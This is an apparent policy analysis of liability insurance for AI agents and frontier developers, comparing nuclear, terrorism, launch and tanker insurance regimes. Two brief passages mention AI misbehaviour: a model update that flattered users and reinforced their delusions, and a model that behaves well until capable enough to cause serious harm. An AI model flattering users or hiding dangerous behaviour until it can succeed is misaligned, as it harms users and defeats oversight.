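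A useful investigation would reconstruct what the agent read, which tools it used and what it decided at each step. It would also examine the company's decisions, such as whether managers ignored a failed test. Aviation investigators similarly look at training and maintenance as well as the broken part. A malicious web page that misled the agent may have changed or disappeared before investigators see it, so the log needs to contain a copy of what the agent read, not just the page's address.

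Poor logs can hurt the insurer, the customer or the victim. If the insurer relies on an exclusion for faults in the underlying model, it normally has to prove that the exclusion applies, so missing records help the customer. If the policy makes logging a condition, missing records could let the insurer refuse the claim. A victim who can't show what the agent did may lose the lawsuit, in which case the insurer owes no damages.

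Insurers therefore have mixed motives about keeping records, as they do in cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a standard report on the causes of an incident before they settle a major claim. Unless the law gives the report some protection or requires companies to disclose incidents, lawyers are likely to keep it as vague as possible.

### Whether exclusions deter risky deployment

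Exclusions could reduce harm in theory. A company that must pay for its own AI errors has no moral hazard, and one that can't show customers proof of cover may lose contracts. Suppose a contractor with $200,000 in assets uses an AI tool that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million injury. A precaution would halve that chance, which would save society $5,000 a year on average. (These figures are invented too.)

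| Contractor's insurance | Contractor's average saving from the precaution | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cover at a flat price, $10,000 deductible | $50 a year | $1 million |
| AI exclusion | $1,000 a year | $200,000 |
| Affirmative cover priced by risk, $10,000 deductible | $5,000 a year | $1 million |

The exclusion gives the contractor twenty times the incentive to take the precaution that silent cover does. It also costs the victim $800,000, and a precaution that costs $2,000 a year would still not be worth buying. Affirmative cover does better on both counts, but only if the insurer can see whether the contractor has taken the precaution and lowers the premium for it.

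The contractor must also know about the exclusion for it to discourage anything. Kenneally says that many companies have lost AI cover without realising it, and Fenwick warns that some insurers have narrowed their cover by changing definitions, which customers may notice only when they make a claim.

Broad exclusions also do little to separate careful companies from careless ones. Under CG 40 47, a contractor that checks every AI calculation has the same cover as one that checks none. Checking would still save it money by preventing uninsured losses, but it can be sure of keeping its cover only if it stops using generative AI. Few companies seem to be doing that. In a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan, 38 percent of contractors said AI was having a measurable effect on their business in 2026, up from 17 percent in 2025. The exclusions spread during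 the same period. The survey can't show how fast AI use would have grown without the exclusions, and no study has yet measured their effect on accidents.

Exclusions probably deter some large companies, which have assets to lose and employ people to read their policies. Such a company can also set up a captive, an insurer it owns, to cover what other insurers exclude. The company then bears its own losses and has money set aside for victims. A small contractor usually can't set up a captive, and its victims are the most likely to go unpaid.

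Lam defends exclusions, arguing that without them underwriters might refuse some customers altogether, which would leave even victims of ordinary accidents without compensation. Exclusions may also create demand for policies that expressly cover the excluded risk, as they did with cyber insurance. But businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when insurers removed hacking from general ones. Trades Coverage found no state-licensed insurer selling a separate policy that would restore the AI cover contractors were losing.

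## Covering losses too large for ordinary insurers

Insurers exclude faults in widely used AI models because one fault could bring claims from thousands of customers in the same week. Insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim each year. (The figures in this and the other AI examples below are invented.) If the accidents are unrelated, claims average $10 million a year and exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years.

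Now suppose all 1,000 companies run their agents on one model, and the only danger is a 1 percent chance each year that the model fails for everyone. Claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer would typically pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion. Insuring more users of the same model would only increase that loss.

To be sure of paying, the insurer would need about $1 billion of capital. If investors wanted 8 percent a year for risking it, the capital would cost the insurer $80 million a year, eight times its average claims. The premium for $1 million of cover would rise from $10,000 to $90,000 per customer, before expenses, and few companies would buy it. The insurer could instead cut each policy's limit to $100,000, so that the worst year cost $100 million, or refuse to cover failures of the model at all.

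So far, AI insurers have mostly relied on low coverage limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues think private insurers as a whole could survive a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions, though it would strain them. Above that, they expect most of the money to come from governments.

### Where shared losses could come from

AI deployers share cloud providers and software for building agents, as well as models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so an outage at one of them could stop many agents at once. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce software.

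A deliberate change to a model can also cause a shared loss. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Agents could also trigger chain reactions among themselves, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study such chain reactions full-time.

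They are somewhat reassured that most companies building on these models keep a rival's model as a backup. This helps in an outage, but it does little when a model keeps running and gives wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies didn't want to build reactors without insurance, and insurers had no record of accidents to base prices on. In 1956 a group of insurers agreed to share the risk and offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the following year. It required reactor operators to carry insurance, promised up to $500 million of federal money for damage above the insured amount, and limited what the industry could owe.

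Congress later replaced most of the federal money with pledges from the operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, gives the current amounts in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million per site |
| Pledges | All operators, up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
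| Surcharge on the pledges | All operators, up to 5 percent more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Nobody has promised to pay | Congress would decide |

Operators pay their pledges only after an accident that costs more than the private insurance covers. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this as the industry insuring itself. Federal regulations limit an operator's payments to $24.7 million per reactor in any one year (eCFR, *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*), so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

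Because an operator might not have the money it pledged when an accident happens, it must show every year that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit from a bank or enough spare cash flow. If an operator defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf, claim its property and suspend its licence.

Trout and colleagues describe the government as a third layer above the insurers and the operators. But federal indemnity no longer covers large reactors, though it still covers smaller ones and some other nuclear facilities, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the NRC. If an accident at a large plant used up the insurers' and operators' layers, the law provides only that Congress will review the accident and do what it thinks necessary.

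The system also channels liability to the operator. The operator's policy covers almost anyone who might have helped cause an accident, including parts suppliers, so victims can draw on one fund whoever was at fault. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which keeps insurers from paying for the same accident under dozens of policies.

Operators have needed the system for one major accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available. No accident has yet tested whether the operators' pledges would work.

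### What nuclear insurers do about safety

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which manages the pool, sends engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. It charges more for large reactors and for those near valuable property or many people, then adjusts the premium with a credit or surcharge based on the plant's own record. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. A surcharge on that amount is small compared with the cost of running a nuclear plant, so the premium alone gives an operator little reason to spend much on safety.

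ANI also puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve for claims. After ten years it refunds part of that money, with the amount based on the whole industry's claims record. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve premiums from 2008. A decade with few claims therefore benefits every operator, but sharing the refund weakens each operator's own incentive to prevent claims.

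The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). It mainly covers damage to their own plants, which isn't liability insurance, but it gives each member a direct stake in how the others behave. One policy NEIL issued to a Texas plant had a premium of $4.8 million and a limit of $1.5 billion, and NEIL could demand a further payment of up to ten times the premium, or $47.9 million (Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, 2014). NEIL is the only company that sells the $1.06 billion of clean-up cover that the NRC requires, so operators can't easily leave for a less demanding insurer.

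NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and share good practice. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, INPO once brought about the dismissal of an operator's two top executives by telling the company's board and the NRC about warnings the executives had ignored.

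### Who made reactors safer

The best evidence for the insurers is that they judged the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

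That is impressive, but a high premium can also reflect caution or the cost of capital. The study also came out two years after the Three Mile Island accident, which had made people more pessimistic, and it doesn't show that insurers prevented any accidents.

Trout adds that the engineering ratings of American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) agree with the NRC's reports and with an INPO safety index. This suggests that insurers can tell good plants from bad ones. But ANI counts a plant's record with regulators when it sets premiums, so some agreement is automatic. In *Engineering for Safety*, ANI describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO.

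The NRC can shut a plant down, and it ordered expensive changes across the industry after the 2011 Fukushima accident. INPO can embarrass managers in front of their peers, and managers take its warnings more seriously because the NRC might act on them. ANI's surcharges probably had little influence by comparison. The insurers' most important contribution may have been NEIL's membership rule, which keeps every operator under INPO's inspection. No study has compared similar plants with and without the rule, so nobody knows how many accidents it prevented.

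### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics have long called the limit on liability a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. In 1985 Senator James McClure replied that the government had never paid a dime in claims. This doesn't answer the objection, since a company that doesn't have to buy cover saves money even in years without an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that a cap on liability does not limit the harm.

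The subsidy's size depends on how likely the worst accidents are. Arceneaux and colleagues collected operators' estimates for five plants, whose most extreme accidents would cost $6 billion to $57 billion. The operator of Fermi 2 in Michigan, the most expensive case, put the chance of such an accident at about one in 139,000 a year. About $41 billion of the damage would exceed today's cover, so the average uncovered loss is roughly $300,000 a year, less than a third of a typical premium.

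The insurers' and the government study's estimates of the accident's probability differed by a factor of fifty. If the accident were fifty times more likely, the average loss would be about $15 million a year. In either case, an insurer would charge more than the average loss because it would need capital to cover a year with a very large loss. The Fukushima accident cost $200 billion, which suggests that the upper estimates may also be too low.

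The cap can affect safety even if the subsidy is small. Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge that an operator has less financial reason to prevent a very large release of radiation than a smaller one, because it may owe the same amount for both.

### A $20 billion AI accident

Suppose Congress copied the nuclear system for AI, with private insurers providing $500 million of cover and each of five frontier developers pledging $1 billion. The fund could then pay $5.5 billion. If one developer's model caused $20 billion of harm, somebody would have to bear the remaining $14.5 billion.

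If the law caps liability at $5.5 billion, victims bear any losses above that amount unless taxpayers step in. Without a cap, the developer responsible owes the rest. A company as rich as Alphabet could pay it, but a start-up might go bankrupt and leave victims to bear most of it.

Suppose the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save society $100 million a year on average. The table shows who would receive that saving under the cap.

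| Who pays for the accident | Share of the $20 billion | Average yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million |
| The developer responsible | $1 billion | $5 million |
| The other four developers | $4 billion | $20 million |
| Victims or taxpayers | $14.5 billion | $72.5 million |

Even if its insurer passes on the whole $2.5 million as a discount, the developer would spend at most $7.5 million a year on a precaution worth $100 million. Without the cap, a developer that could pay the full amount would spend up to $80 million. Its rivals' pledges would still reduce its incentive, because the rivals would pay $4 billion for its mistake. But the pledges also give those rivals a $20 million incentive to make sure it takes the precaution.

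A liability cap does little damage when it is higher than the firm could pay, since bankruptcy would have limited the firm's losses anyway. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* therefore recommends setting the cap well above what developers are expected to be able to pay. A $5.5 billion cap would be far too low for companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. According to the paper, raising a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers reduce their work rather than take more care. If the work could cause that much damage, reducing it may be a good result.

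### Finding the other $14.5 billion

The five developers could form a mutual and save for the loss. If each paid $290 million a year, the mutual would have $14.5 billion after ten years, ignoring interest and claims. The largest developers could afford this. But if the accident came in the second year, the mutual would have at most $2.9 billion, so it would need reinsurance or the right to demand more money from its members, as NEIL has.

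A mutual insurer could draw on its members' expertise and give them a reason to monitor one another. But the members would be fierce rivals, and might not let the mutual's inspectors see an unreleased model. They might also agree on standards that all of them could easily meet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority backs the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and an AI mutual would probably need similar backing from a regulator. Whether the law should require developers to join is a separate question.

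Larger pledges would raise money without leaving it idle for years. If each developer pledged $3.9 billion instead of $1 billion, the fund would cover the whole $20 billion. After an accident at one nuclear plant, dozens of other operators remain to pay, and they can usually keep selling electricity. But only five developers would be pledging to this fund, and an AI disaster might frighten customers and investors away from all of them just as the payments fell due. The developers would therefore need to set aside collateral or obtain bank guarantees beforehand, which would make pledges more expensive than they look.

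Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors might put $1 billion into a trust and receive interest on it. The trust would use the money to pay claims if a specified disaster happened, and would return it to the investors otherwise. Victims could count on the money even if the developer went bankrupt. But investors want a high return for this risk, and such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of the cover in the cyber insurance market. Some economists hope that the bonds' price would show how dangerous investors think frontier AI is. Trout and colleagues doubt it, because investors know much less about the models than the developers do.

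Each of these arrangements needs a definition of the event that triggers payment. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If criminals used two companies' models to plan an attack and write the software for it, a bond that covered only one of the companies might not pay until a court had decided how much that company's model had contributed.

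### Terrorism cover and the government backstop

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, then the largest loss from any event in the history of insurance. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism or sharply raising the price of covering it. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Many loans required borrowers to be insured, so builders and airlines couldn't meet their lenders' terms. The lack of cover made the economic recovery harder, though fear did more damage to the economy.

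Silent cover for AI could end the same way. If insurers learned from a disaster how much AI risk they had been covering without charging for it, they might exclude AI from every policy at the next renewal. Customers who require proof of insurance would then have to stop using their suppliers' AI systems. The exclusions insurers have begun to add reduce this danger by making the gap in cover visible earlier.

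The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in November 2002, requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most commercial policies, on terms that don't differ materially from those for other losses. Customers can decline it. In return, the government shares the cost of large attacks. An insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government then pays 80 percent of the rest, up to a national limit of $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in terrorism losses would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million.

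Insurers returned to the market, but they pay nothing in advance for the government's help. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. For example, an insurer that expects the government to pay most of a large loss has less reason to limit how many buildings it covers in one district.

Free federal cover would probably do more harm with AI than with terrorism, because a developer decides how its model is trained and when to release it, while the owner of an office tower can do little to stop a terrorist attack. Requiring insurers to offer cover could stop them from excluding AI disasters altogether, but they could still charge so much that few customers would buy it.

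The government could charge for this cover. In the $20 billion example, a fair fee for covering the missing $14.5 billion would be $145 million a year without the precaution and $72.5 million with it. Adding that $72.5 million reduction to the $7.5 million from the table, the developer would gain $80 million by taking the precaution. This is the same incentive as removing the cap would provide, and victims would be more likely to receive the money.

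This works only if the fee depends on the risk. The government's fees for nuclear indemnity depended on a reactor's power output, so a careless operator paid the same as a careful one with a reactor of the same size. Trout has suggested prediction markets could help the government set better fees, but accepts that they need considerable work first. The government could also refuse to cover developers that don't meet security requirements. It has information private insurers lack, such as the results of classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Trout and colleagues propose sharing summary scores with insurers.

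An AI backstop would also need frequent review. In 2021 the NRC advised Congress to extend the Price-Anderson Act by only ten years because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it to 2065. AI models change far faster than reactors, so a cap or fee fixed for forty years would soon be a poor match for the danger.

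### Disasters that no fund can pay for

Some of the disasters that worry AI researchers would cost more than any government could pay. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer has no reason to price that risk accurately.

Insurance can still make these disasters less likely by pricing the risk of smaller losses with the same causes. Suppose thieves who steal a model usually use it for fraud, but might one day use it to design a biological weapon. An insurer that covers the fraud would want the developer to guard the model better, which would also make the weapon less likely. Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses depends on a similar link between smaller harms and disasters. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that such smaller harms may be hard to find.

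That paper proposes that the government charge developers for the uninsurable risk and spend the money on research to reduce it. Such a fee could discourage dangerous projects even though no fund could pay for the disaster. But it would work as a tax based on officials' estimates, and no claims would show whether those estimates were right. Premiums for smaller losses can be based on claims, but past claims may not reveal the danger. A model might behave well through years of ordinary use, keeping its developer's premiums low, and cause serious harm only once it was capable enough to succeed.

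## Writing an insurance requirement into law

Frontier developers probably won't form a mutual or pledge billions of dollars towards one another's accidents unless a law makes them. A small deployer that could never pay for a serious accident has even less reason to buy cover. A legislature that wants either of them insured needs an insurance requirement, and whoever drafts it must decide:

- who has to insure, against which harms and for how much
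- what counts as proof, and who checks it
- what happens when cover lapses or nobody will sell it

Laws on driverless cars, rocket launches and oil tankers have already settled these points, in different ways.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

No American law in force appears to require AI developers or deployers in general to carry liability insurance. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills in five states, listed four AI laws as enacted by August. Three set safety and transparency duties for frontier developers, and Virginia's orders a study of private verification. The tracker lists several more ambitious bills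 as failed, including a New York licensing scheme for advanced AI and Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the proposed liability shield.

A bill that greatly expands liability may still leave insurance voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its model bill lists lawsuits, class actions and civil penalties, but no duty to insure.

The duty to insure appears more often in proposals that no legislature has adopted than in enacted law. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications, combined with strict liability for some harms. Three of the co-authors worked for a Japanese insurance group. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy private liability insurance, backed by an industry pool and federal reinsurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance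 for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission left the question to a later review in its 2022 draft directive on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025.

Driverless cars are the main exception. In *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a report for Connecticut's legislature, Smith (2026) counted 38 states that had liability insurance rules for testing or operating such cars by July 2026.

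### Who must insure

Car insurance is easy to require because the duty to insure is attached to the car, but states disagree about who must arrange it. Iowa puts that duty on the owner of a driverless car, while Michigan puts it on the manufacturer that tests the car. Weil and colleagues expect the burden to move towards manufacturers and software companies, because a passenger in a robotaxi isn't driving and so can't drive carelessly.

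An AI agent has no number plate to show who should insure it, and several companies may be liable for one accident, as three could have been in the earlier gas explosion. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, warn against requiring every potentially liable party to insure. They note that international treaties on compulsory cover usually require only the party that controls the activity to insure.

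The landlord decides how to use the agent, but the software company is probably the better choice to carry the insurance for a standard product, because an agency would then have one company to check instead of thousands of landlords. A landlord that built its own agent would have to insure it.

Faure and Li would require insurance only where an activity could cause serious damage and the liable party might be unable to pay. Europe's "high-risk" label is a poor guide to which AI systems meet this test. It includes software that screens job applicants, which can treat people unfairly but seldom bankrupts an employer. By contrast, a small restaurant might not have the money to compensate several guests badly burned by its serving robot. A requirement based on Faure and Li's test would depend on the physical or financial damage a system can do and the size of the company behind it.

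### Which harms the policy must cover

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a car that crashes while driving itself to pay the victims for injuries and property damage. The insurer then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victims don't have to prove that the software was defective. If the owner failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer must still pay other people who were hurt, but it can claim the money back from the owner.

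Under a similar rule for AI agents, the landlord's or software company's insurer would pay the injured neighbour's $900,000 and could then try to recover it from the developer. An insurer handles many such claims, so it can afford experts and learn which developers' models keep causing accidents. But it would need the agent's logs to win, and if it often failed to recover its money, it would charge careful deployers higher premiums to cover developers' mistakes.

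The law must also specify which losses the insurer may not exclude. If it required only "$1 million of general liability insurance", a company could comply with a policy that carries the standard generative AI exclusion, and the policy would pay nothing to people harmed by its generative AI. The car insurance rules cover only injury and property damage, so if the law copied them too closely, a customer who lost money on a chatbot's bad advice, as Jake Moffatt did, would have no claim on the compulsory policy.

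### How much cover

The minimum insurance that states require for driverless cars varies widely. Nineteen states require the same coverage as for ordinary cars, which in Texas is $30,000 for one injured person, $60,000 for everyone injured in a crash and $25,000 for property. California requires at least $5 million. Alabama requires $100,000 for private vehicles, $1 million for those a business operates and $2 million for commercial motor vehicles. No state has a minimum above $10 million.

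Some of these differences are hard to justify by risk. New Hampshire requires $5 million of coverage while a company tests a car, but after deployment the minimum falls to $75,000 per crash. A crash after deployment injures people just as badly, though the car may be safer by then.

United States launch law bases the amount a company must cover on the damage its launches could cause. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, calculates the "maximum probable loss" for each licence, which is the largest loss that has at least a specified chance of happening. The company must insure for that amount or show another way of paying it.

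An AI regulator could do the same if it knew how likely losses of each size were. Suppose, using invented figures, that a deployment has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing a loss above $10 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one above $100 million and a 1 in 20,000 chance of one above $1 billion. The regulator would choose one of these probabilities as its threshold and require cover for the matching loss. The last column shows how often cover would fall short for at least one company if 200 companies ran equally risky deployments and their accidents were unrelated.

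| Threshold | Cover each company needs | Chance per year that at least one company's loss exceeds its cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $10 million | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 18% |
| 1 in 20,000 | $1 billion | 1% |

The risk is the same in every row, but the third row requires ten times as much cover as the second. No calculation can determine whether the increase is worthwhile.

The chance of a loss large enough to draw on the extra $900 million of cover is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, so the cover would pay out between $45,000 and $900,000 a year on average. Trout reports that cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, which would be $450,000 to $4.5 million a year for the extra cover. At the 6 to 10 percent that insurers mentioned for frontier developers' catastrophe cover, it would cost $54 million to $90 million a year. A legislature might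 accept the lower price and reject the higher one, although the victims would be equally exposed in both cases.

The FAA's rules show how much judgment goes into setting the threshold. For the same rocket, the FAA considers harm to the general public if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million, but damage to government property only if its probability is at least 1 in 100,000. Congress also capped the required insurance at $500 million for the public's claims and $100 million for the government's, however large the calculated loss.

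The estimates behind the calculation can also be wrong. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA was still valuing each casualty at $3 million, a figure it had used since 1988. The FAA at least knew the rocket's route, its fuel and roughly how many people lived below, but nobody has a comparable curve for an AI agent. If the real chances in the example were ten times higher, a 1-in-1,000 threshold would require between $100 million and $1 billion of insurance.

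For ordinary deployments, a short list of fixed amounts like Alabama's would be easier to defend than a calculation built on guesses. The amounts could rise with the agent's permissions, such as the largest payment it can make without approval. A separate calculation for each licence makes more sense for a few frontier developers, because a regulator could spend months on each one. In either case, the agency should publish its threshold separately from its estimates, so that critics, and eventually courts, can tell which they disagree with.

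### What counts as proof

Many of the 38 states accept self-insurance, a deposit or a surety bond in place of a policy. Faure and Li favour this flexibility for AI. If only an insurance policy counted, insurers would in effect license AI systems, and a useful system could disappear because no underwriter understood it. They point out that BP had no outside insurance when its Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, yet it paid enormous claims from its own resources. A company relying on its own assets would need regular checks, since it could lose them within months.

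Trout wants the opposite for frontier developers. They could not use their own captives or simply show that they had the money.

Faure and Li disagree with Trout because they want the requirement to solve a different problem. They are mainly worried about companies that can't pay, and a rich company that sets money aside has solved that problem. Trout is more worried about rich companies that race or misjudge the danger. A captive insurer does what the company that owns it wants, so it won't make an overconfident owner more careful.

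A law could let a developer cover most of the required amount itself if an outside insurer bore a fixed share of every loss. If the law required $2 billion in coverage and the insurer's share were one fifth, the insurer could lose up to $400 million. That is enough to justify inspecting the developer closely, but less than the roughly $500 million at which Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse coverage.

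AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for extreme risks that traditional insurance can't cover. A regulator could accept these bonds as proof of financial responsibility, but only if the event that triggers payment matched the harm for which the developer was liable.

### Who checks, and what happens when cover lapses

After the Exxon Valdez spill, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required tankers to show that they could pay for a spill in American waters. The Coast Guard issues a certificate to ships with acceptable proof, and it can turn away or detain a ship without one. Launch companies generally have to send the FAA evidence of insurance 30 days before a flight. Regulators can make these checks easily because a tanker has to enter a port and a rocket needs a licence.

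Illinois has a similar rule for frontier AI. Its 2026 law prohibits anyone from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement with a state agency and paying a fee. The legislature could add a certificate of insurance to that filing. Ordinary deployers file nothing, so the company that supplies the model might have to ask them for proof of insurance before it lets their agents make payments or control equipment.

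Private insurers can be very effective gatekeepers. CSIS notes that a tanker needs liability insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil facilities. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Anyone who can cut off required insurance can stop an activity, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety, so a law on AI insurance should specify the grounds on which an agency may reject an insurer or a certificate.

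Cover can also end while the system is running. A company that guarantees a tanker's liability has to give the Coast Guard 30 days' notice before withdrawing, and it remains responsible for spills that happen before the withdrawal takes effect. The same period could apply to AI agents. If an agent that reads tenants' messages were shut down on the day a premium payment failed, reports of gas leaks might go unread, but an unlimited grace period would make the insurance requirement meaningless.

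Claims that arrive years later are harder to deal with. The Future of Life Institute's bill would let victims sue for up to six years after discovering an injury. It would also hold developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after they release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A developer could release such a model, let its policy expire and go out of business, and nobody could recall the downloaded copies. The law would therefore have to require developers of these models to buy the full five years of cover, or post a deposit, before release.

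Some victims will have no insurance policy to claim against, perhaps because they can't tell which AI system harmed them. Faure and Li suggest a guarantee fund for these cases. Britain's motor insurers already pay for a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. If every AI company paid a flat fee into such a fund, companies would have less incentive to prevent harm, as happened with the state funds for fuel tanks. The fund should therefore pay only when no insurer or company can.

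### When nobody will sell the cover

The tanker rule nearly took effect with no one willing to issue the guarantees the Coast Guard wanted. Mutual clubs owned by shipowners covered most of the world's tankers, but they refused to issue the guarantees because the rule let victims claim directly from the guarantor, who would have few of an insurer's usual defences. Shipping companies warned that oil imports would stop. The government kept its December 1994 deadline for tankers, and new specialist companies began selling the guarantees shortly before it. The clubs kept providing ordinary cover, and oil imports continued.

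A firm deadline may not produce insurance for AI as it did for spills. The clubs had insured spills for years and objected mainly to the legal terms, so a newcomer had to take on only a limited extra risk. Many AI insurers, by contrast, are avoiding the risk itself. Specialist AI policies cover at most about $50 million, and CSIS says OpenAI has reportedly been unable to get more than about $300 million of cover. A $2 billion requirement would be nearly seven times that.

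Space launch law never requires a company to buy more liability insurance than the world market offers at a reasonable cost, even if the calculated loss is higher. This limit allows launches to go ahead without full coverage, but it leaves somebody else to bear the difference. A similar limit for AI would also give developers a reason to argue that every quote was unreasonable. An agency could limit abuse by granting relief from the full insurance requirement for one year at a time and requiring the company to restrict what its system does in the meantime.

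Faure and Li would make insurance compulsory only once the market can supply enough cover. For catastrophes caused by frontier AI, that could mean waiting indefinitely, because insurers have little reason to study a risk that nobody has to insure. Trout would instead have the government create the market. It would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they didn't. Regulators can use such an association to make insurers share a risk that none wants alone. Trout expects its premiums to be substantially higher than a mutual's, which would give developers a reason to form the mutual.

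*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) describes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. The mutual would need time to hire staff, raise money and agree on its first standards. A law that took full effect the day it passed would shut down the developers it was meant to insure, so the required coverage should probably start near what the market can already supply and rise on fixed dates.

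### A broad requirement or a narrow one

Trout compares two versions of a requirement and strongly prefers the narrow one.

| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small, frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or breakdowns across many AI agents |
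| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial rating | No minimum | High |

Under the broad version, Trout expects specialist insurers to compete for customers, charge too little and learn the risk only as claims come in. They would spread their attention over many small policies and exclude catastrophes wherever they could, while the largest AI companies insured themselves through their captives. Under the narrow version, one insurer would probably cover a few enormous risks, with no competitors and a great deal to lose. Trout thinks insurers do most to prevent losses under those conditions.

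The comparison is a little unfair to the broad version, because a legislature could remove several of the faults Trout gives it. It could ban captives and AI exclusions for small deployers too. The $100 million minimum is a more serious problem. Trout says professional cover for technology companies typically costs 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit. At those rates, $100 million of cover would cost $300,000 to $3 million a year, which could exceed a small software company's revenue. Cover of $1 million would cost $3,000 to $30,000. Many small companies could afford that, although $30,000 would still be a burden, and large companies would gain an advantage over them.

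A modest requirement for small deployers could be worth having even if it prevented few accidents, because it would help compensate the people who are injured. Drivers have to insure for much the same reason. In the earlier example, an injured person received only $200,000 of a $1 million loss because the contractor had no other assets and its insurer had excluded AI. Requiring $1 million of AI cover would have left that person $800,000 better off, even if the insurer did no inspections, though it would rate poorly on Trout's measure, which is how much harm a requirement prevents.

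Limiting this duty to agents that can injure people or move clients' money would follow Faure and Li's advice and exempt the many companies that use AI to draft emails. It might also exempt the contractor, if the contractor's AI tool only gave advice. A legislature would have to decide whether protecting the contractor's victims justified making every user of such tools buy insurance.

Stetler's plan differs from Trout's in that its industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe. Insurers can most easily tell which developers are careless from these losses, so pooling them could hide that information and make careful developers pay for careless ones. The pool would do less damage if each developer's contributions depended on its own claims.

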